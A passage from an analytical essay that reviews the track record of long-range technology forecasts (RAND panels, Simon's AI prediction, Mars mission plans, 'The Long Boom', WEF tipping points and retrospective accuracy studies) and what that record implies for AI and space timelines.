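Panelists also estimated when they actually expected each weapon, so they had to guess whether a crash programme would happen. This widened the range of answers by about 40% for a typical weapon. These figures measure only what the panelists believed, since nobody developed the same weapon both with and without a crash programme, but they suggest that experts thought government decisions could matter as much as technical difficulty.

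The space panel did not give separate dates for different levels of funding, although the United States was then running the largest crash programme in the history of spaceflight. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at about 4.4% in 1966 and fell to about 1% by 1975. If the panel had given one date for a lunar base with Apollo's level of funding and another without it, readers in 1970 would have known which to use.

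### Human-level AI and Mars, both in the 1980s

Experts outside RAND gave even earlier dates. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years, which implied human-level AI and equally capable robots by 1985.

Simon forecast what machines could do, not what employers would use them for. He thought people would keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment on rough ground, and in some face-to-face services.

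Many people at the time expected equally dramatic change. According to *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (The American Interest, 2020), optimists and pessimists were equally sure that automation would bring a revolution, and the dean of Washington's cathedral worried more about automation than about nuclear war. A third of RAND's automation panel expected social upheavals. But one RAND respondent objected that technology was changing no faster than it had in the previous hundred years.

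In September 1969, four years after Simon's forecast and two months after the first Moon landing, the Space Task Group offered President Richard Nixon several options for what should follow the Apollo programme. Vice President Spiro Agnew led the group, and its members included the head of NASA. The most ambitious option included a lunar surface base in 1980 and a first Mars expedition in 1983. A slower one had the base in 1983 and the expedition in 1986, and the slowest left the Mars date open. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun had shown the group an even faster plan, in which two ships would leave for Mars in November 1981 and a crew would land the following August.

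Anyone who believed both forecasts would therefore have expected human-level AI and people on Mars within about three years of each other. The experts worked in separate fields and neither date depended on the other, but both groups had just seen a decade of extraordinary progress. AI researchers had written the first programs that could prove theorems and play draughts. Spaceflight had gone from the first satellite to a Moon landing in twelve years. It was natural to expect another decade like that, and forecasts made this way can agree without adding much support to each other.

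The forecasts failed for different reasons. Simon extended a trend from well-defined problems, such as proofs and puzzles, to all human work, which turned out to be vastly harder. More money alone could not have produced AI that could do all human work by 1985. The Cray-2, the fastest computer of that year, could do about two billion calculations a second. A single AI chip from 2022 can do roughly half a million times as many, though at lower precision. Researchers also lacked the methods and the huge collections of digital text now used to train AI.

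The Mars plan failed because the government did not fund it. The most ambitious option would have needed roughly twice NASA's budget at the time. In a 1969 Gallup poll, 53% of Americans opposed spending money on a Mars landing and 39% supported it. Nixon said in March 1970 that space had to compete with other national priorities, and in 1972 he approved only the space shuttle. The government cancelled the last three planned Moon landings and, in 1973, the nuclear rocket engine that would have powered crewed flights to Mars.

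The plan's failure is strong evidence that a timetable is only as reliable as its funding. It is only weak evidence that the plan's engineers misjudged the technology, because nobody knows whether more money would have put people on Mars by 1983. The slowest option, which had no Mars date, was the closest to what happened.

The cuts also explain four of RAND's failed forecasts: the lunar base, the flights past Mars and Venus, the Mars landing and the mining of the Moon. All four needed a large programme of human spaceflight to continue after Apollo, so one change in government policy was enough to prevent them. A common cause can delay a group of milestones as easily as it can bring them forward.

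Later writers on space gave more attention to whether people would want to pay. Brown (1985), in *Space Ventures and Society*, a report for NASA, described several possible histories of space up to 2076 that differed mainly in how society's values changed. In the most pessimistic one, people cared more about safety, health and the environment than about new technology. A review of earlier frontiers in the same report suggested that the only good reason for optimism was that space might return enough wealth, knowledge or power to those who invested in it.

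### The Long Boom

In July 1997, when the internet was spreading quickly and the American economy was growing fast, *Wired* magazine published "The Long Boom" by Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden. They described 25 years of prosperity up to 2020, driven by five waves of technology: personal computers, telecommunications, biotechnology, nanotechnology and alternative energy. They presented it as a hopeful scenario, not a firm prediction.

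| In the scenario | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists map the human genome | Early 2000s | Yes: a draft in 2001 and a fuller version in 2003 |
| A fifth of Americans buy groceries remotely | 2005 | No, only a small minority did |
| Doctors perfect a gene therapy for cancer | 2012 | Partly: regulators approved one for a type of leukaemia in 2017, but most cancers still have none |
| Tiny machines repair cells | Late 2010s | No |
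| China has the world's largest economy | 2020 | Yes after adjusting for prices, no at market exchange rates |
| Almost all new cars are hybrids, most of them running on hydrogen | 2020 | No: fewer than one new car in a thousand used hydrogen |
| The world economy doubles every twelve years | Up to 2020 | No: it grew by about 3.5% a year, which doubles it in twenty |
| People land on Mars | 2020 | No |

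The scenario was most accurate where researchers were already well into a funded project. The Human Genome Project had begun in 1990, with a budget and a method that worked, and machines for reading DNA were getting faster. The forecast for economic growth was based on a few very good years continuing for a quarter of a century. An economy that doubles in twelve years grows about 6% a year, and the world economy has never kept that up for decades.

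Hydrogen cars show how a product can work and still fail to sell. Toyota began selling one in 2014, but few drivers would buy it without filling stations, and companies would not build stations for so few drivers. Battery cars had a similar problem, but owners could charge them at home, and the batteries were getting cheaper each year because phones and laptops used them too.

The Mars date was common at the time. According to the National Space Society, an American group that supports space settlement, the forecast book *Reality Check* also gave 2020 for people on Mars, and its most distant prediction was for 2030. The society now considers those dates far too optimistic. It thinks a crew probably won't leave for Mars until industry has developed the space between Earth and the Moon, a major political force decides to go, or a billionaire stays interested for long enough. Elon Musk is still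 interested, but SpaceX has missed every target date for Mars that has passed.

Schwartz and Leyden also listed ten events that could spoil their scenario, and the list has proved more accurate than the scenario. It included a new cold war between the United States and China, a corrupt or nationalist Russia, a rise in terrorism that made countries retreat in fear, and an uncontrollable plague. Versions of all four have happened, although the Covid pandemic killed far fewer than the 200 million people they imagined. If the ten events were independent and each had only a 10% chance of happening, the chance of avoiding them all would have been about 35%.

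### The World Economic Forum's 21 tipping points

In 2015 the World Economic Forum published *Deep Shift*, a survey of more than 800 executives and experts, mostly from information technology, on when they expected 21 "tipping points" to occur. A majority expected 20 of them by 2025.

The percentages in the table are shares of respondents, not probabilities. For example, 78% of people can expect an event even if each of them thinks it only slightly more likely than not.

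| Tipping point | Expected it by 2025 | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of people wear clothes connected to the internet | 91% | No |
| 90% of people have free, unlimited data storage | 91% | No: Google ended free unlimited photo storage in 2021 |
| A trillion sensors are online | 89% | Almost certainly not: about 20 billion devices were connected |
| First robotic pharmacist in the US | 87% | Arguable: robots were preparing doses at a San Francisco hospital in 2011 |
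| 10% of reading glasses are connected to the internet | 86% | No |
| 80% of people have a digital presence | 84% | Probably not: about 74% used the internet |
| First 3D-printed car in production | 84% | Arguable: small firms made vehicles with many printed parts |
| First government to replace its census with big data | 83% | Arguable: Denmark has used official registers since 1981 |
| First implantable mobile phone on sale | 82% | No |
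| 5% of consumer products are 3D-printed | 81% | No |
| 90% of people use smartphones | 81% | No |
| 90% of people have regular internet access | 79% | No: about 74% |
| 10% of cars on US roads are driverless | 78% | No: far below 1% |
| First transplant of a 3D-printed liver | 76% | No |
| AI performs 30% of corporate audits | 75% | No, although many auditors use AI |
| First government to collect tax through a blockchain | 73% | Arguable: Ohio let businesses pay in bitcoin in 2018–19 |
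| Appliances and devices account for over half of home internet traffic | 70% | No |
| People make more trips in shared cars than in private ones | 67% | No |
| First city of over 50,000 people without traffic lights | 64% | Arguable: Thimphu, in Bhutan, already had none |
| Blockchains store 10% of world GDP | 58% | No: cryptocurrencies peaked at under 4% |
| First AI on a company's board of directors | 45% | Arguable: a Hong Kong firm announced one in 2014 |

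Thirteen of the tipping points required a certain number of users, products or devices, or a certain share of a total. On average, 79% of respondents expected each to happen by 2025, but probably none did. The other eight required only a first example, which is much easier to achieve than widespread use, and whether six of them happened is arguable.

The wording of the "firsts" was too loose for a forecast. In four of the six arguable cases, an example already existed when the survey came out. Thimphu, for example, has no traffic lights because police officers direct the cars by hand, but the question was presumably about driverless cars that need no signals. Someone who knew about Thimphu could have answered that the tipping point had already passed, while someone who took the question as intended might have said 2040. Their different readings of the question would then look like a disagreement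 about technology.

A simple check in 2015 could have shown that some of the numerical forecasts were implausible. Americans own about 280 million cars and buy about 16 million new ones a year. For 10% of all cars to be driverless, there would have to be 28 million of them, which is nearly two years of all new sales. Even if half of all new cars had been driverless, selling that many would have taken three and a half years. To meet the forecast date, manufacturers would have had to start selling them at that rate by the middle of 2022, and regulators would have had to approve them before that.

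Other forecasts identified real trends but overestimated their speed. The share of people online rose from about 40% in 2015 to 74% in 2025, a bigger increase than in the previous decade. The value of cryptocurrencies grew more than a hundredfold, from about 0.025% of world GDP to a peak of about 3.6%, but still fell far short of the target. That target was also badly defined, because GDP measures what the world produces in a year, while a blockchain records who owns things.

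Connected clothes failed mainly because few people wanted them. In 2017, Google and the clothing company Levi's released a jacket that let cyclists control their phones by brushing a sleeve. The technology worked well enough, but most people could just take out their phones, and Google ended support for the jacket in 2023.

Sceptics can also underestimate demand. Time's 1966 article described home shopping by video phone, and reported that sceptics were sure it would flop because women liked to get out of the house and handle the goods. They seemed to be right when the online grocer Webvan went bankrupt in 2001, but Americans now make about a sixth of their retail purchases online. The list of 100 expected innovations in *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, covers what engineers might achieve rather than what customers would buy. Uncertainty about demand matters more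 for some milestones than for others. A fusion plant would sell electricity, which people already buy, and few people would refuse a drug that safely added decades to their lives, but nobody yet knows how many would pay to raise a family on Mars.

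## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

Studies that score a whole collection of forecasts by one set of rules are a fairer test of forecasting than single examples, which can be chosen to show success (the human genome) or failure (the Moon base). The success rates in these studies still range from 14% to 76%, and much of that difference comes from their different scoring rules.

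*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compares Americans' predictions from those years with what happened. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how eight experts graded the 100 innovations that Kahn and Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) tests which features of a forecast are associated with accuracy. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), by Carie Mullins, a co-author of the 2013 study, applies nearly the same rules to forecasts of population, energy, the economy and technology made at least ten years ahead. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) grades predictions from the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020.

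| Study | Forecasts graded | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | Predictions by Americans, 1890–1940 | It had come true or was coming true | Under 50% |
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | The judges' average rating was "okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 technology forecasts | It happened close to the forecast date | About 38% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond that |
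| Mullins | 435 forecasts at least ten years ahead | The same | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 forecasts for 2020 | The technology was available by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Fye and colleagues, like Mullins, counted a forecast as "close" if its error was no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A 1990 forecast of an event in 2000 was close if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

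Wise also found that specialists predicted their own fields no better than other people did, and that predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict when a fusion plant will open but misjudge how it will change people's lives.

### Why the success rates differ

The measured accuracy of forecasts depends heavily on how strictly their dates are judged. Suppose somebody in 1995 forecast a weapon for 2020. Under the 30% rule, the weapon would have to appear between mid-2012 and mid-2027, so the forecast would fail if it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count that forecast as a success, because they asked only whether the technology existed by 2020. They accepted a complete system that had passed its tests in any country, even if no army was using it.

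The 30% rule allows only small errors in short forecasts but much larger ones in long forecasts. A 33-year forecast can be almost ten years out in either direction and still succeed. If two forecasts made in 1967 for 2000 came true in 1991 and 2009, both would count as successes, even though the events were 18 years apart. A forecaster with a perfect score under this rule could therefore still be wrong about whether several milestones would arrive in the same decade.

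The rule also produces odd failures. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations on Earth would have in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972, so Mullins recorded an error of 13 years, although the forecaster had not said when anyone would build the antennas. Another forecast, that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, was correct but gave no arrival date to test. Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, listed these problems and advised against drawing major conclusions from it.

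Many of the scores depend on the grader's judgment because the forecasts are vaguely worded. The panel in RAND's 1964 study expected a central data storage facility with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, points out that this could have come true in different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of users. The panel also forecast a lightweight rocket weapon for soldiers by 1984. Soldiers had carried bazookas since 1942, so the panel presumably meant something else, but Mullins's researchers could not tell what.

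Partial credit raises the score too. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades its own one-year predictions. Its reports from 2018 to 2025 had 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Their accuracy is 48% if partial hits count as misses, 57% if they count as half and 67% if they count as hits. Kott and Perconti's 76% rises to 89% if a forecast also counts as correct for pointing to a line of research that still looks promising.

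Researchers also choose which forecasts to grade, and the ones they leave out may be more or less accurate. An extension of the Fye study began with 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Analysts found 2,092 clear enough to assess but could check only 1,055. Mullins could check 435 of 761. The success rate in the Mullins study was 35%, but it would have been 20% if all the unchecked forecasts had failed and 63% if they had all succeeded.

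The choice of forecaster can also make forecasts look more accurate than they usually are. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that about 80% of the predictions in a 1901 book by H. G. Wells were at least partly right, but people still read Wells's predictions partly because so many came true. One of Kott and Perconti's five sources was a novel whose accuracy they call uncanny, and they would have been less likely to notice a novel that got everything wrong.

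Finally, the graders knew how history had turned out when they decided what each forecast meant, so a sympathetic grader could choose the reading that matched what happened. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has claimed 86% accuracy, and a supporter backed this figure with a list of 147 predictions. The software engineer Dan Luu graded the same list and got 7%. Some of that gap must come from the graders, because the predictions and outcomes were the same.

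Two people could reduce this problem by dividing the work. One would turn each forecast into a yes-or-no test using only the original document, and the other would check the outcome. The first person would still find it hard to ignore what they know about later technology, such as the internet, when writing the tests.

Some results depend less on the grader. The futurist Andy Hines, who had found his own forecasts about 67% accurate, was surprised by Albright's low figure and graded Kahn and Wiener's list himself. He found that 49% of the innovations had clearly arrived by 2000, near the judges' 45%. Another 25% came close, so a lenient grader could have reported 74%.

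### What Kahn and Wiener's score can show

A score of 45% could be impressive or poor, depending on how hard the forecasts were to make. Albright's judges gave some of their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, and satellites that broadcast directly to homes. They gave some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Muehlhauser (2016) notes in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same 100 innovations. If most engineers already expected businesses to rely on computers, Kahn and Wiener deserve little credit for predicting it.

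The score is more useful for judging Kahn and Wiener's confidence. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list, which is ambiguous. But they followed the list with 25 "less likely" possibilities, on which they would bet at odds between one to five and five to one, equivalent to probabilities of 17% to 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they gave each of the original 100 more than an 83% chance, and concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

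Overconfidence of this size causes larger errors in forecasts that combine several events. If three independent innovations each have an 83% chance of arriving by 2000, the chance of all three is 57%. If the true figure is 45% each, the chance of all three is 9%. Overestimating each innovation's chance by a factor of less than two therefore overestimates the combined chance by a factor of six.

Mullins tried to provide a baseline by calculating how often a random guess would succeed. If an event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years, a random guess at its date falls within the 30% window about 21% of the time. Mullins concluded that every forecasting method beat this rate, but expert panels succeeded in only 10 of 58 cases, or 17%. The statistical test showed that the panels did not do significantly worse than guessing, but not that they did better. Muehlhauser found the baseline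 unconvincing because many of the forecasts were not about dates.

### The better record in computing

In Albright's study, about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields. Kott and Perconti found a similar split sixteen years later. Forecasts about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 87% accuracy, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 65%. Accuracy was lowest, at 50%, for forecasts about weapons fired at targets in plain view, including lasers and electromagnetic guns. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why.

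Albright's explanation is that computers had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable for years by 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend. This fits Mullins's sample, in which forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for expert opinion. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from RAND's 1964 study, while the trend forecasts came from two United Nations reports and one by NASA. The two groups therefore differed in subject as well as method, and either could explain the gap in success rates.

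The NASA report *Outlook for Space* also suggests that hardware isn't always harder to forecast than software. Of its 28 forecasts, 19 succeeded, the best result of any large group in the study. Two space forecasts from 1975 that Muehlhauser quotes concern the data rate of relay satellites and the antennas at ground stations, equipment that engineers had been improving for years and that already had customers. The lunar bases and crewed flights to the planets that RAND forecast needed new government programmes. Whether a forecast extends a trend or predicts something that has never been done may matter more than whether it concerns computers or other machines.

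By that standard, the measured abilities of AI models and the cost of launching a tonne of cargo are good candidates for forecasting, but the first birth on Mars is a poor one because there is no trend to extend.

### Whether this makes early dates for AI more believable

The better record of computing forecasts is a reason to trust forecasts about AI more than forecasts about settlement. It doesn't help readers choose between an expert panel's median of 2050 for AI and a model's date of 2027, because both are forecasts about computing. The accuracy of a field's past forecasts also doesn't determine how soon its milestones will arrive, since even a field with a poor forecasting record can advance unexpectedly quickly, and one with a good record can still have distant milestones.

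Human-level AI is also very different from the innovations on Kahn and Wiener's list. Early forecasts of it, including Simon's in 1965, were decades too early. Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Simon and Minsky worked in the field that Albright's judges later found the most predictable, and they made their forecasts at about the same time as Kahn and Wiener.

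In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, 29 years late. Computers had improved enormously by then, as anyone extending the trend would have expected, but in 1958 nobody knew how much computing power a champion would need. To predict when machines will reach a milestone, forecasters need to know how good the machines have to be as well as how fast they are improving.

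The argument that today's AI forecasts are probably too optimistic because these early ones were is less persuasive now than when Muehlhauser (2016) examined it in *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?*. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) describes an analysis of 64 resolved questions that found only weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected AI progress too soon. Most experts were surprised by how quickly language models improved in 2022 and 2023, according to Planned Obsolescence, and progress has continued to exceed forecasts since.

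Recently, however, some milestones have come earlier than expected and others later. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares AI researchers' forecasts with the results. The researchers expected that in 2026 AI would write simple sorting programs and give good answers to questions with no definite correct answer, but it did the first in 2021 and the second in 2022. They also expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by the middle of 2021, but none had done so when the magazine published its comparison.

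The record therefore supports an earlier date for AI that can think at a human level than for an off-Earth settlement, mainly because AI's progress in thinking can be measured from current trends, while there is no comparable measure of progress towards raising children on Mars. The record gives much less support to an early date for AI that can also do physical construction.

### Do forecasters miss everything at once?

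If a forecaster predicts AI, fusion power and a Mars base by 2040 and none of them arrives, the forecaster could have made three separate mistakes or one that affected all three forecasts. Suppose each forecast has a 35% chance of success, the overall rate in Mullins's sample. If the errors are independent, all three succeed about 4% of the time and all three fail about 27% of the time. If the forecasts always succeed or fail together, those figures rise to 35% and 65%. Three failures would then provide little more evidence about the forecaster's judgment than one would.

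One mistaken assumption can spoil many forecasts. Luu blames most of Kurzweil's misses on his assumption that nearly everything grows exponentially. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and that within a decade it would be adding more than a year annually. Luu puts the actual gain at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Kurzweil made the same assumption about computers and the economy, so his errors in those fields are not independent evidence.

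Kahn and Wiener's score also suggests that a single mistake affected many of their forecasts. If their 100 innovations had been independent, each with an 83% chance of coming true, there would have been almost no chance of fewer than half doing so. They must have been too confident about a large part of the list, perhaps because the 1950s and 1960s had led them to overestimate the general pace of change.

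Other evidence suggests that forecasts don't all err in the same direction. RAND's panels expected some developments too early and others too late. Mullins's analysis includes 58 forecasts by expert panels, nearly all from RAND. When Mullins checked, 39 of the predicted events had not happened, and the 19 that had happened typically came six years sooner than the experts expected. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also erred in both directions, underestimating AI and overestimating climate equipment.

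Counting forecasts of events that have not happened would show that forecasters expect things too soon much more often than too late. Mullins reports that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, as do Fye and colleagues, but an error in years can be calculated only for an event that has happened. In Mullins's sample, that leaves out 187 of the 423 forecasts used in the analysis, or 44%. Some of these were not really about dates, but most of the rest were too early by an unknown number of years.

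None of these studies appears to have measured whether forecasters who are too early about one field tend to be too early about others. Their statistical tests mostly treat forecasts as independent, which exaggerates how much evidence the forecasts provide. Mullins's 435 forecasts come from 16 documents, or about 27 each. If the results within a document had a correlation of just 0.1, a hypothetical figure, the 435 forecasts would provide about as much evidence as 120 independent ones (435 ÷ (1 + 26 × 0.1)).

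The closest thing to a test across fields is the record of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and human spaceflight on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. In the eighth review, Brooks (2026) judged that the predictions had held up well but had been a little too optimistic overall. Only 19 remain open, and none is due before 2030. However, measuring a correlation between fields would require records from many forecasters.

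If forecasts for several milestones share the same error, the milestones can also still arrive close together, but in a different decade than predicted. Suppose a forecaster expects human-level AI in 20 years and a Mars base in 25. If both take twice as long, they arrive after 40 and 50 years, much later than forecast but still within ten years of each other. If only the Mars base takes twice as long, it arrives 30 years after AI. Since 2022, AI has run ahead of forecasts while physical technology has fallen behind them, which looks more like the second case.
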